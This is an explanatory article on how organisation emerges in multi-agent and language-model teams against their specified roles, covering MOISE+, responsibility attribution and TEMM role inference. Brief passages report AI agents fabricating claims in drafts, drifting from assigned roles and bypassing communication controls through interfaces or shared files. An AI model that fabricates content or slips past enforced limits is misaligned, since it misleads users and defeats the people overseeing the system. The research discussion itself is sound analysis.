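# Explaining emergent organisation in multi-agent systems against their specified roles and hierarchies

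## Specified and emergent organisation in groups of agents

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment and usually exchange messages. In many recent systems, each agent is a large language model with its own instructions and tools. Such a group has an organisation, in which the agents divide the work and some direct others. A designer can specify this organisation in advance, but it can also emerge from the way the agents interact, and then it may differ from the design.

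Suppose a company runs a team of four agents that produces market reports. On the designer's chart, a manager sets the task and gives orders to a researcher, a writer and a checker. In the message log, the manager posts the assignment and then sends almost nothing. The writer tells the researcher which figures to find and tells the checker which paragraphs to read and when to stop, and both comply. The writer leads the team in this way run after run, although the chart gives it no authority.

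*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. A goal is a state that an agent or the whole group is meant to bring about, such as a draft in which every figure has a source. A role is a named position with expected behaviour and duties, which an agent can take up or leave. For example, a program that fills the role of "checker" is an agent, and another program could later replace it in that role. An authority link exists between two agents, or two roles, when an instruction from one obliges the other to act. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of what it observed and did during one run.

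The chart in the example shows the team's specified organisation, which consists of the roles, goals, duties, permissions and authority links that the designer sets. The writer's leadership is part of the emergent organisation, a regular division of work and influence that arises from the agents' interaction without anyone specifying it. Some papers call this implicit organisation. The division must be regular, so a single run in which the writer happened to give an order would be very little evidence of it. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (Abbas, Shaheen and Amin, 2015) cites the organisation theorist Galbraith for the same point, that an organisation consists of patterns of behaviour that are fairly stable and change slowly.

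An analyst cannot observe an emergent organisation directly and has to infer from trajectories who did what and who led whom. This inferred organisation can be wrong. If the manager had put all its orders in a shared document that the log did not cover, and the writer had only passed them on, the writer would look like the leader to an analyst who had only the messages.

The agents themselves may not know how their group is organised. Boissier and Hübner (2009), in *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations*, distinguish the specification from both the "organisation entity" and each agent's local picture of the organisation. The agents build the organisation entity as they interact, each interpreting and obeying the specification in its own way. Their local pictures can contradict one another, and the whole may be visible only to an outside observer. The four agents' answers about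 who is in charge are therefore further evidence to weigh, and they may conflict.

### Organisation-centred and agent-centred design

*A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) describes two starting points for a designer. In organisation-centred design, the organisation exists first, and the agents are supposed to follow it. In agent-centred design, the agents come first, and their behaviour produces whatever organisation there is. Abbas and colleagues give the ant colony as an example of the agent-centred approach, since all the rules are in the individual ants and an observer finds the colony's division of labour afterwards. They consider unpredictability the main weakness of this approach, because local rules can produce group behaviour that the designer did not intend.

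*Organisation Oriented Programming of MAS* (Hübner, Kitio and colleagues, 2009) classifies systems by whether they start from the agents or from the organisation, and by what the agents know about their organisation. Among systems that start from the agents, members of a swarm have no representation of the group's organisation, whereas agents that form coalitions reason about one another. In both cases, somebody has to observe the organisation to describe it. In systems that start from the organisation, the chart may be only a design that programmers build into each agent, or it may be a document that the agents can read while they run.

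Jensen (2010), in *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, built agent-centred and organisation-centred teams for the same computer game, in which two teams place bombs in a maze and try to eliminate each other. The agent-centred players had short code and reacted quickly, but it was difficult to make them move correctly from one goal to the next, and testing a transition required running the whole system. The organisation-centred version forced clearer thinking about goals before programming began. Its code was wordier, and its explorers lost time waiting for a special agent to announce the next goal. This is one programmer's experience with one game, and Jensen deliberately did not rank the designs by overall team performance, since a better strategy could have determined the result. The comparison does illustrate a benefit of a written specification,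 because the organisation-centred version stated the order of the goals, which existed only in the agents' behaviour in the agent-centred version.

Many systems fall between specified and emergent organisation. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) describes groups that vote for a leader, follow it until a task is finished and then disband the hierarchy. The designer specifies the role of leader and the voting rule, and the agents' interaction determines who holds the role. Moore argues that fixed roles are simpler to design and can embody knowledge of the field, but they leave the group less able to adapt when an agent fails or the work changes.

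Emergent organisation can still appear in a system with an organisation-centred design. Van Duijn and colleagues arrange studies of language-model groups along a similar spectrum, from assigned roles to open-ended interaction, and warn that role-based systems regularly behave in ways nobody designed. The market-report team, for example, was designed from an organisation chart, but the writer leads it even though the chart does not assign the writer that role.

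### A specification written out: the MOISE+ model

The standard example of an organisation-centred specification is MOISE+, which Hübner, Sichman and Boissier introduced in their 2002 paper and illustrated with a football team. The model has a structural part, a functional part and a deontic part, which covers duties and permissions. Later researchers have extended it, and *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines it with a method that trains several agents together by trial and reward.

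The structural part holds roles, groups and links. A role here is a set of constraints that an agent ought to follow once it agrees to play that role in a group. A link has the form link(*a*, *b*, *t*), where *a* and *b* are roles and *t* is one of three types:

- acquaintance (acq): agents in role *a* may hold information about agents in role *b*;
- communication (com): they may also send them messages;
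- authority (aut): they may also control them.

Each type of link includes the one before it, so link(*a*, *b*, aut) implies link(*a*, *b*, com), which implies link(*a*, *b*, acq). Roles can inherit from more general roles. If the coach has authority over players, and an attacker is a kind of player, the coach has authority over attackers. The designer also sets how many agents may hold each role and which roles one agent may combine. Two roles are incompatible by default.

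The functional part consists of goals, plans and missions. A plan breaks a goal into smaller goals, and agents achieve these in sequence, in parallel, or by choosing exactly one. A mission is a set of goals that an agent commits to as a whole. The deontic part links roles to missions. The expression per(*r*, *m*, *tc*) means that an agent in role *r* may commit to mission *m* during the periods *tc*, and obl(*r*, *m*, *tc*) means that it ought to, which implies that it also may.

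*Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) works through a specification for an editor and several writers who produce a paper, and the market-report team can be specified in the same way. Researcher, writer and checker inherit from a general role, "worker". The structure needs three links: link(manager, worker, aut), link(worker, worker, com) and link(worker, manager, com). Exactly one agent fills each of the roles of manager, researcher, writer and checker. The specification declares no roles compatible, so no agent can be both writer and checker. The top goal, "report delivered", has four subgoals, achieved in sequence: "task set", "sources collected", "draft written" and "claims checked".

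| Role | May give orders to | Mission | Deontic relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | researcher, writer, checker | set the task; deliver the report | permission |
| Researcher | nobody | collect the sources | obligation |
| Writer | nobody | write the draft | obligation |
| Checker | nobody | check the claims | obligation |

The manager has a permission because it decides whether to start a report. Once it starts one, the other three have obligations, and the sequence determines when each may begin. For example, the writer can pursue its goal only after the researcher has achieved the previous goal.

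This specification lets us describe the oddity in the message log more exactly. The writer breaks no rule by sending messages to the researcher, because a communication link joins them, but the specification has no authority link between them, link(writer, researcher, aut). A message asking for last year's sales figures has the same wording whether the researcher treats it as a request from a colleague or as an order. Any evidence that the writer has authority in practice would be in how the researcher responds over many messages, for instance when the writer and the manager ask for different things.

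Hübner and colleagues intended the specification to determine only part of what an agent does. They represent its effect with sets, where *E* is all the behaviour possible in the environment and *P* is the behaviour that serves the group's purpose. The structure confines the agents to a set *S*, which should bring *E* ∩ *S* closer to *P*, and the plans identify a set *F* of approaches that have worked before. The agents are left to move from the remaining useless behaviour into *P* themselves. The model leaves out agents' private goals, and the paper expressly does not cover how agents come to follow the rules or fail to.

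### Enforced roles and requested roles

Software can make some rules impossible to break. Boissier and Hübner call this regimentation, in which a mechanism outside the agents blocks the forbidden action. They reserve "enforcement" for rules that an agent can break, where the system detects the violation, judges it and may apply a sanction. In everyday speech, a rule is enforced when software blocks violations, and that sense is more convenient for language-model teams. Here, an enforced role is one whose limits the surrounding software imposes, and a requested role is one the agent is only instructed to play.

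In *S-Moise+*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2005) built software that enforces much of a MOISE+ specification. A central program keeps the current state of the organisation and blocks any change that would put too many agents in a role, combine incompatible roles, or commit an agent to a mission outside its permissions and obligations. An interface attached to each agent blocks messages to agents with which it has no communication link, though an agent can avoid this control by bypassing the interface. The authority link was the only element of the specification that the software did not ensure. Hübner and his colleagues thought that ensuring it would probably require changing how the agents reason.

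That difficulty has carried over to language models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that assembles prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of the work. A designer can therefore specify a role in text the model reads or in code that runs regardless of what the model writes.

The text of a prompt can name an agent's role, list its duties and state whose instructions it should follow, but these are requests that the agent may not follow. CAMEL, a framework in which two models solve a task by conversation, depends heavily on such prompts to keep each model in its role.

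Tool permissions are code that lists the functions the harness will run for each agent. If only the checker's list includes the function that publishes a report, the writer cannot publish one, even if it announces that it has.

Routing code determines which agent receives which message and whose turn comes next. A designer can build a lot of organisation this way, as in two systems that imitate software companies. MetaGPT passes documents from a product manager to an architect and on to engineers, and ChatDev takes pairs of agents, an instructor and an assistant, through design, coding and testing. Van Duijn and colleagues say that both hard-wire their organisation, in contrast to AutoGen, a toolkit that lets developers define agents and conversation patterns. Even when the order of phases is hard-wired, the instructor's authority still depends on the assistant's answers, because code can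 deliver an instruction and give the assistant the next turn but does not make the assistant carry the instruction out.

This kind of enforcement works best for prohibitions. A harness can stop the writer from publishing, but it cannot make the manager do its job, and the manager in the example fails by omission. Side channels weaken even the prohibitions. If the writer and the researcher can both edit a shared file, the writer can leave orders there even though the routing code doesn't let it message the researcher directly. Permissions can also give an agent influence that the chart does not show. When only the researcher can search the web, every other agent has to rely on it for searches, whatever its rank.

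The same chart can represent different mechanisms. The line from manager to writer may be a sentence in a prompt in one system, and in another a control that holds back the writer's output until the manager approves it. If the writer ignores the sentence, the request did not bind it. Waiting for approval is little evidence of whether the writer accepts the manager's lead, because it had no other way to proceed.

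### Three questions about a group

Disputes about emergent organisation often run together three questions that need different evidence.

**Is there any organisation?** Four agents with different role titles may not form a team. Each could write a whole report on its own while a script picks the best one. Four copies of one model may also behave alike simply because they read the same task, without dividing the work or influencing one another. A detailed organisation chart does not prove that the agents are organised, because it records the designer's intentions.

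To describe the organisation, the analyst has to say who does which work and who directs whom. Evidence that the agents depend on one another is not enough to establish this. If the checker's behaviour changes whenever the writer's does, the writer may be giving the orders, the writer may be responding to the checker's objections, or both may be responding to the manager.

Conformance is the degree to which the agents' behaviour matches the specified organisation. An analyst can sometimes judge it without reconstructing the whole emergent organisation. If every report must be checked before publication, for example, one unchecked report is a breach, whoever was leading. But the specification must be precise enough to determine what counts as a breach. In MOISE+, an agent has only the authority that a link grants it, so the writer's orders fall outside the specification. A prompt that only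 tells the manager to lead the team doesn't specify whether the writer may lead as well, so the designer would have to decide afterwards whether the writer had overstepped its role or filled a gap in it.

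## Why roles locate responsibility and self-organisation obscures it

Suppose one of the team's market reports reaches a client with a wrong sales figure. According to the message log, the writer told the researcher to take its numbers from a web page, which was a year out of date, and the researcher did so. The writer later told the checker to stop after the second page of the draft, so the checker never saw the wrong figure on the third page.

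Responsibility has two meanings here. The first is a duty set out in the specification, which anyone could have read before the run began. The checker, for example, is obliged to achieve the goal "claims checked". The second is causal contribution, the extent to which an agent's actions helped to bring about the outcome, which an analyst can establish only afterwards. A checker can neglect its duty without causing harm if the draft happens to contain no errors, and an agent can cause harm while doing everything its role requires.

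A role states an agent's duty directly, but it helps to find causes only if the agent behaved as the role says. On the chart, the researcher collects the sources, so an outdated source points to the researcher's judgement. In this run the writer chose the source, so a designer who relied on the chart would correct the wrong agent. The duties still show that the checker left work undone and that the writer had no authority to excuse the omission.

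A multi-agent system can be easier to debug when its agents keep to their roles. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of building medical teams from language models. Some designers give each agent a medical speciality and combine the opinions, while others give each agent a task in a standard workflow. They argue that the workflow is easier to debug step by step because decisions follow a predictable path. This is a position paper and does not measure how much debugging time the workflow saves.

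### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this difficulty in governments and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the usual remedies, which assign responsibility by place in the hierarchy or to the group as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

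Under the usual causal test, a person's act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains why this test fails in organisations. An official can say that somebody else would have done the same thing, which may well be true because people in organisations are often interchangeable. But if the excuse works for one official, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. The excuse would be even more plausible for a team of agents that are copies of one model, since any of them might have picked up the same task.

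This test usually leaves a long list of causes, and Thompson holds that singling one out depends partly on what we expected of each person. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but if the executive's failure was a dereliction of duty, we can legitimately cite it as one of the most important causes. Stated duties therefore help an analyst choose among causes even in the causal inquiry, and in a team without them the analyst has one less reason to choose one cause over another.

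Describing the outcome narrowly also helps to locate responsibility. In Thompson's example, the environmental harm from an oil spill may have no individual cause on a strict test, but the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well probably has one. Similarly, "a bad report" could have come from any of the four agents, but the outdated figure on page three came from a source that the writer chose.

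In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think it is too quick to conclude that responsibility in such cases is missing or unattributable in principle, a conclusion they attribute mainly to method. By 2017 Thompson himself thought that inquiries could pursue individuals much further than they usually do, although the damage often exceeds what those individuals could reasonably answer for. For the remainder, he proposes appointing people to monitor the organisation's structure and make or recommend changes, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect this. He admits the irony that this creates more hands, though with more precisely defined responsibilities.

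Thompson was writing about people, and it is contested whether a program can act in ignorance or under compulsion in his sense. His causal criterion still applies to programs with little change, and the people who design and oversee a team of agents remain answerable in the ordinary way.

### Degree of responsibility

Thompson's causal test has only two results, cause or no cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. Their main example is an election that Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, since B would also have won by 10 to 1, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody's vote helped to cause his victory. They therefore measure how far the situation is from one in which a particular vote would have been decisive. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend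 on the agent, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1).

An agent that is not a cause of the outcome has degree 0.

If B wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote for B became decisive. The count would then be 6 to 5, and B would lose if one more voter switched. So *k* = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If B wins 6 to 5, each of the six votes for B is already decisive, so those voters have *k* = 0 and a degree of 1. The five who voted against B have a degree of 0.

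The sum of these numbers varies from case to case. Eleven voters with 1/6 each add up to 11/6, and six voters with 1 each add up to 6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports research finding that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

In the case of the wrong sales figure, suppose the checker would have caught the error had it read page three. Then a better source would have prevented the mistake, and so would a checker that kept reading, or a writer that never told it to stop. The researcher, the checker and the writer each have degree 1, so the measure cannot rank them. The specification can, since only the checker had an obligation to check and the writer had no authority to stop it. (Work on failure attribution often breaks such ties by time, and picks the earliest decisive error.)

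Redundancy lowers each agent's degree of responsibility. If two researchers had independently supplied the same wrong figure, and either copy would have reached the report, neither would be decisive unless the other's figure changed, so each would have degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers want this in a fault-tolerant system, where no component should have a high degree of responsibility for an outcome. A design that protects a team against single failures therefore also leaves each member less responsible when several failures coincide.

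To calculate the degree, the analyst has to know the relevant facts and how each variable depends on the others. For an election, these are the votes and the majority rule. Nobody has the corresponding equations for a language model, so an analyst would have to rerun the checker with page three included to find out whether it would have caught the error. This would probably take many runs, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Even if the equations were known and every variable had only two values, the calculation would be at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which no efficient general method is known.

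Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected its action to have, given what it believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullets and all consider each rifle equally likely to hold them, each marksman has degree of blame 1/10. These numbers are not moral verdicts, because the definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives an agent had.

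An analyst can also calculate blame from what an agent should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects bears no blame for a death when judged by what he believed, but a lawyer may argue that he should have known, since the literature documents them well. A role can supply this standard for an artificial agent. If the checker's duty includes opening every source, an analyst can judge it by what the sources would have revealed, but without a stated duty the analyst can judge it only by what it happened to know.

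### Why self-organised behaviour resists explanation

Many hands and missing counterfactuals complicate the analysis of any team, including one that follows its chart. Emergent organisation adds further difficulties.

An outcome can depend on a combination of actions, so that no single agent's behaviour accounts for it. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems* (Luo, Liao and Meyer, 2021) describes two trains approaching, from opposite ends, a tunnel that has room for only one. The agents driving the trains tell each other how urgent their journeys are. The more urgent train goes first, and if they are equally urgent, train 1 does. Neither agent can guarantee a safe passage by following its own rule, since the other might not follow its rule, but together they can. The safe passage is therefore best attributed to both agents.

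Roles can also change during a run. Suppose the writer gives ten of the first twelve orders in the message log and the checker gives two, and the reverse is true of the next twelve. An analyst who counts orders over the whole run will find twelve each and conclude that the two shared the leadership equally, although the writer led the first half and the checker led the second. The analyst has to decide where to divide the run before counting, and the chart doesn't help, because it gives neither agent authority.

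Even a complete record can support several causal accounts. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case in which two accurate throwers, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the causal model contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the model also includes which rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree rises to 1 and Billy's falls to 0. But this result depends on considering a case in which Billy throws and misses. If the analyst rules out that case as unreasonable for an accurate thrower, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) includes the caveat that there is not necessarily a "right" model.

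An analyst reading the message log faces a similar choice about how much detail to model. In a model that includes only orders and actions, the writer is a cause of the researcher's use of the outdated source. A more detailed model might also include when the researcher opened the web page. If the researcher had already chosen that page when the writer's order arrived, the order changed nothing, and the writer, who appeared to be leading, was commenting on a decision the researcher had made.

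Finally, there may be no stated duty to compare the behaviour with. Luo and colleagues alter the trains' rule so that each agent goes only if its journey is more urgent than the other's. When the journeys are equally urgent, both trains wait forever. Both agents have followed the rule, so the fault lies in the rule itself, and responsibility returns to whoever wrote it. This case is easier than many because the rule is written down. When an organisation arose without written rules, an analyst can describe how the writer influenced the checker, but needs a standard from elsewhere to judge that the writer should have let the checker finish.

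### Finding the coalition behind an outcome

Luo and colleagues look for explanations at the level of coalitions, meaning any subset of the agents. Each agent in their framework has a local rule with two parts, which determine whom the agent takes information from in a given state and what it does with that information. They then define three properties of a coalition:

- It is semantically independent with respect to a result if its members bring the result about by following their rules, whatever the other agents do.
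- It is structurally independent if its members take no information from outside the coalition while they follow their rules.
- It has full contribution to the result if it has both kinds of independence and no smaller coalition within it does.

Both kinds of independence are necessary because either can occur without the other. An agent may be able to secure a result whatever the others do, but need a message from one of them to choose the right action. Two agents may also need each other's actions to succeed even if they never communicate.

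A designer who wants to change a result can start with the coalition that has full contribution to it. In one example, brokers sort users into communities with shared interests. A coalition of two users and two brokers has full contribution to the formation of one community, so changing the other users' interests does not change that community.

The search takes a lot of computation, because confirming that a coalition is the smallest means checking the coalitions inside it. A coalition of *n* agents has 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets, which is 16 for four agents and more than a million for twenty. Luo and colleagues reduce the work by drawing a graph of who takes information from whom. They arrange the agents in layers, so that each depends only on agents in lower layers, and then consider only coalitions that include everyone their members depend on. In an example with five agents, this reduces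 the number of coalitions to check from 32 to fewer than ten.

The shortcut assumes that the graph has no loops. Luo and colleagues propose shrinking any loop to a single point, which is a serious limitation for conversational teams. If the writer and the researcher answer each other, the method treats them as one unit. In a team where everyone replies to everyone, the only coalition left is the whole team. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that proving that all the agents together produce the system's behaviour does not explain anything.

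Several coalitions may also have full contribution. Luo and colleagues claim that two different coalitions that share a member can never both have full contribution to the same result, but a vote among three agents is a counterexample. Suppose two votes pass a proposal, and each agent's rule is to vote yes without consulting anyone. Any two agents can secure the result, but none can alone. All three pairs therefore have full contribution, even though any two of the pairs share a member.

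The framework applies most directly to simple programs, because it requires rules that always give the same action for the same information. A language model's prompt is not such a rule. An analyst could still draw the information graph from a team's messages, but would miss orders left in a shared file, because the framework treats communication as the only form of interaction.

### Systems that explain their own behaviour

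Another approach is to have the system generate the explanation. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews the research on this. It covers 105 of the 507 publications found by searching four digital libraries. Only 56 of those 105 define explainability, even implicitly.

Beyer and colleagues require an explanation of behaviour to include the features that led to it, at least one reason for it, and the steps it took. A self-explaining system must produce these explanations itself while in use, though it may do so after the behaviour. Only 24 of the 105 studies met this definition, which the reviewers admit they applied with some flexibility. They also rated the systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Five implemented systems reached Level 2, at which a system recognises when behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. The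 higher levels, which begin with explanations tailored to different audiences, existed only as concepts. The field has no accepted standard for evaluating explanations.

The review's search terms covered self-explanation, self-interpretation, self-diagnosis and self-reflection, but not self-organisation or multiple agents. Many of the 105 studies explain a single classifier, such as one that reads medical images. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers have not agreed on what a self-explaining system is, but much weaker evidence about how well self-organising groups can explain themselves. Only four of the studies proposed distributing their approach over multiple agents as future work.

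Beyer and colleagues do not count a log as an explanation, because it records what a system did but leaves the reader to work out why. By their definition, the market-report team's log shows the steps taken but doesn't explain why the checker obeyed the writer. However, Beyer and colleagues think log-based systems could become self-explaining with relatively little extra effort.

### When a role label misleads

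Role labels can mislead, although the case for roles so far has assumed that they describe their holders at least roughly. Thompson's objection to assigning responsibility by hierarchy also applies to artificial teams. The manager is an obvious agent to blame for the market report because it is at the top of the chart, but its main contribution was to stay silent. Xian and colleagues add a problem specific to language models, which do not consistently stay in their assigned roles over conversations of many turns. An agent labelled "checker" may check carefully at the start of a run and be rewriting paragraphs by the end. Someone who knows only the label will have a definite answer about who did what, but it may be wrong, whereas an analyst who begins without a chart at least knows that the question is still open.

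A designer can make a role label more reliable by enforcing part of the role in software. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system in which one agent drafts the text, a second checks its claims with full access to the sources, and a third judges the argument without any access to them. The software withholds the sources from the third agent, so the restriction does not depend on the agent following instructions. This makes it easier to trace the cause of an error. If a false claim survives, the analyst can rule out that the third agent misread the source, unless another agent passed the source text on.

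Across 474 tasks, the agent that checked claims classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. In one case, the system received a task it could not complete honestly, and over five rounds of feedback it went from attempting fabrication to refusing and proposing alternatives. According to Waites, nobody had instructed the agents to do this. If so, the roles alone do not explain the refusal, and some of the group's behaviour emerged from interaction even though software enforced the roles' limits.

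The evidence is observational. Waites had no comparison group in which the agents shared all the information, and he used a single family of models, so something other than the access limits may have produced the results. The system also drafted the paper about itself, while Waites directed and corrected it.

### Commitments made during the run

A self-organised team can still have stated duties if the designer leaves the division of work open but requires the agents to record it as they go. They can record it as commitments, which are logged promises by one agent to another to bring about a result if a condition holds. For example, the checker might promise the writer to check every claim once the draft is posted. If the draft is posted and page three remains unchecked, the promise is broken, and software can detect this without knowing the checker's official role. To take over directing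 the researcher, the writer would have to propose the arrangement and the researcher would have to accept it.

This answers part of the objection to self-organisation. The duty arises during the run but before the outcome, so an analyst can compare behaviour with it. The log also records when a duty passed from one agent to another, which would keep the analyst from averaging two periods of leadership into one. However, the resulting organisation is only partly emergent, because the designer has specified how agents make and release promises, even though the agents decide what to promise.

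A language model may break a logged promise, just as it may fail to follow a requested role. A checker can write "I will check every claim" and then stop at page two. The log makes the breach visible but does not prevent it, and a reader cannot tell from the log whether the checker stopped because the writer told it to or because it ran out of room for more text.

Commitments also cover only the influence that agents declare. The writer may lead the team because it replies faster than the manager and the others act on the first message they receive. None of them would have promised to follow the writer, so the commitment log would not show that it led.

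## Inferring roles from the behaviour of trained agents

Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually cannot make promises, because they learn to choose actions by trial and reward and never put into words what they are doing. Without promises to record in a commitment log, an analyst has to infer their organisation from trajectories alone. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Soulé and four colleagues, introduces MOISE+MARL, which includes a method for doing this. MOISE+MARL also lets a designer impose roles and goals during training, so an analyst can compare the specified organisation with the one inferred afterwards.

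In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together over many runs, called episodes. At each step, an agent receives an observation and uses a rule, called its policy, to pick an action. MOISE+MARL uses a standard model of cooperative training, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which each agent sees only part of the environment, chance can affect what happens next, and all agents receive the same reward. For example, if a kitchen team receives 20 points for every dish it delivers, the reward is the same regardless of which agent chops the onions. Because such a reward does not assign tasks to particular agents, a division of labour that appears without further guidance is emergent.

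### How roles and goals enter training

The designer writes a specification in the MOISE+ model and translates it into three functions, which the paper calls constraint guides:

- The role action guide takes an agent's trajectory so far and its latest observation, and returns the actions that its role allows next.
- The role reward guide adds a penalty to the reward if the agent takes an action that its role does not allow.
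- The goal reward guide adds a bonus if the agent's trajectory contains a sequence of observations and actions that is characteristic of the goal.

Listing every trajectory that should earn a bonus would be tedious, so the designer can write a pattern instead. For example, a pattern might require an agent to see an order and fetch an onion, and then allow it to chop at most twice. Any trajectory that contains this sequence matches the pattern, whatever else the agent did.

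Each allowed action has a constraint hardness, *ch*, between 0 and 1. At every step, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below *ch*, the agent must choose an action that its role allows. Otherwise, it can choose any action. With *ch* = 0.7, the role restricts the agent in about 70% of steps. With *ch* = 1, the default, the agent can never choose an action outside its role.

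The MOISE+MARL paper describes hardness this way in its prose, but its formula for the agents' expected reward reverses the rule, so that an agent chooses freely when the random number is below *ch*. The penalty also differs, as it is multiplied by *ch* in the prose and by 1 − *ch* in the formula. The experiments support the prose's rule for choosing actions, since agents with a hardness of 1 never broke their roles. The formula's version of the penalty makes more sense, because an agent that cannot leave its role does not need a penalty.

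A mission's bonus is the weighted sum of the bonuses for its goals, and it counts only during the periods for which the specification assigns the mission. The formula multiplies this bonus by

1/(1 − *p* + *ε*),

where *ε* is a small positive number. The paper does not define *p*, but elsewhere it codes an obligation as 1 and a permission as 0. If *p* follows the same coding and *ε* is 0.1, the formula multiplies the bonus for an obligatory mission by 10 and the bonus for a permitted one by about 0.9. An obligation in MOISE+MARL is then just a much larger incentive. An agent can still neglect it when something else earns more, whereas it cannot leave a role with a hardness of 1.

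MOISE+MARL carries over only roles, missions, permissions and obligations from the MOISE+ model. The paper treats links between roles, including authority links, as inherent in the roles and provides no guide for those links.

### How TEMM reconstructs an organisation

After training, the analyst runs the agents through test episodes and records their trajectories. The analyst then uses Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL (TEMM) to infer roles, goals and duties from them.

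TEMM defines a role by the longest sequence that is common to the trajectories of all agents in that role. It groups the trajectories using hierarchical clustering, which typically starts with each trajectory in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. The merges form a tree called a dendrogram, and the analyst chooses where in the tree to stop merging. TEMM also infers inheritance between roles when one role's common sequence contains another's. The structural part of organisational fit measures how far the agents' behaviour departs from the sequences of the inferred roles.

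**Goals and missions.** A joint observation combines what all the agents observe at one moment. For each episode, TEMM draws a graph of how the team moved from one joint observation to the next, and it merges these graphs. It finds paths that pass through similar joint observations using K-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around their averages. A goal is a set of joint observations that successful teams reach. In a kitchen, the cooks might see a full pot while the servers see a clean plate at some moment in every successful episode, and TEMM could treat that moment as the goal "dish cooked". The paper suggests looking for the narrowest set of joint observations through which the agents move together. TEMM can arrange goals in sequences and choices, but not in parallel. A mission consists of the goals that one or more agents achieve. The functional part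 of the fit depends on the distance between the agents' joint observations and the inferred goals.

**Obligations and permissions.** If the agents in a role achieve only the goals of one mission during a certain period, TEMM infers an obligation. If they sometimes achieve other goals too, it infers a permission. TEMM therefore infers duties from regular behaviour, whatever the reason for that behaviour. A kitchen agent might do nothing but serve because it cannot reach the chopping board, and TEMM would still record an obligation to serve. Such an obligation cannot show that an agent failed in its duty, because it describes only what the agent did.

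The paper defines organisational fit as the sum of the structural and functional parts but gives no formula for either. A gap should shrink as behaviour comes closer to the inferred roles, but the fit score rises, so the calculation must include a conversion that the paper omits. All the scores are below 1, although two scores between 0 and 1 could add up to 2. The paper calls its description of TEMM informal and refers readers to its code for details.

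Later work from the same group is more exact about roles. *Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) describes KARMA, a framework for training agents that adjust how many copies of each program a cloud service runs. KARMA compares two agents' sequences of actions using dynamic time warping, which stretches the sequences to match each other as well as possible and adds up the remaining differences, so an agent that chops for three steps before cooking counts as identical to one that chops for one step. However, KARMA's account of its role analysis does not define an overall fit score. The introduction to CybMASDE, a software platform that began in a doctoral project on cyber-defence, lists a tool called Auto-TEMM but does not define the score either.

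### A worked example with four trajectories

This invented example simplifies TEMM's search for roles. A designer specifies three roles for four agents in a kitchen. The chef cooks, the assistant fetches and chops ingredients, and two servers plate, carry and serve the dishes. Any agent may wait or wash up. The designer trains the agents without enforcing these roles, and one test episode produces the following trajectories, shown without observations.

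| Agent | Specified role | Actions in order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chef | fetch, chop, cook, wait, cook |
| B | Assistant | fetch, chop, wash, cook, chop |
| C | Server | wait, plate, carry, serve, wash |
| D | Server | plate, carry, wait, serve, wash |

To compare two agents, we find the longest sequence of actions that both trajectories contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Their distance is the fraction of the five actions that this sequence leaves out. A and B share "fetch, chop, cook", so their distance is 2/5, or 0.4. C and D share "plate, carry, serve, wash", so theirs is 0.2. A and B each match either server on only one action, "wait" or "wash", so the distance is 0.8.

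Clustering therefore merges C with D at a distance of 0.2, A with B at 0.4, and the two pairs at 0.8. The widest gap between merges is from 0.4 to 0.8, so a reasonable place to stop is before the last merge, which leaves two roles. The specification has three roles, but the chef and the assistant both work as general cooks.

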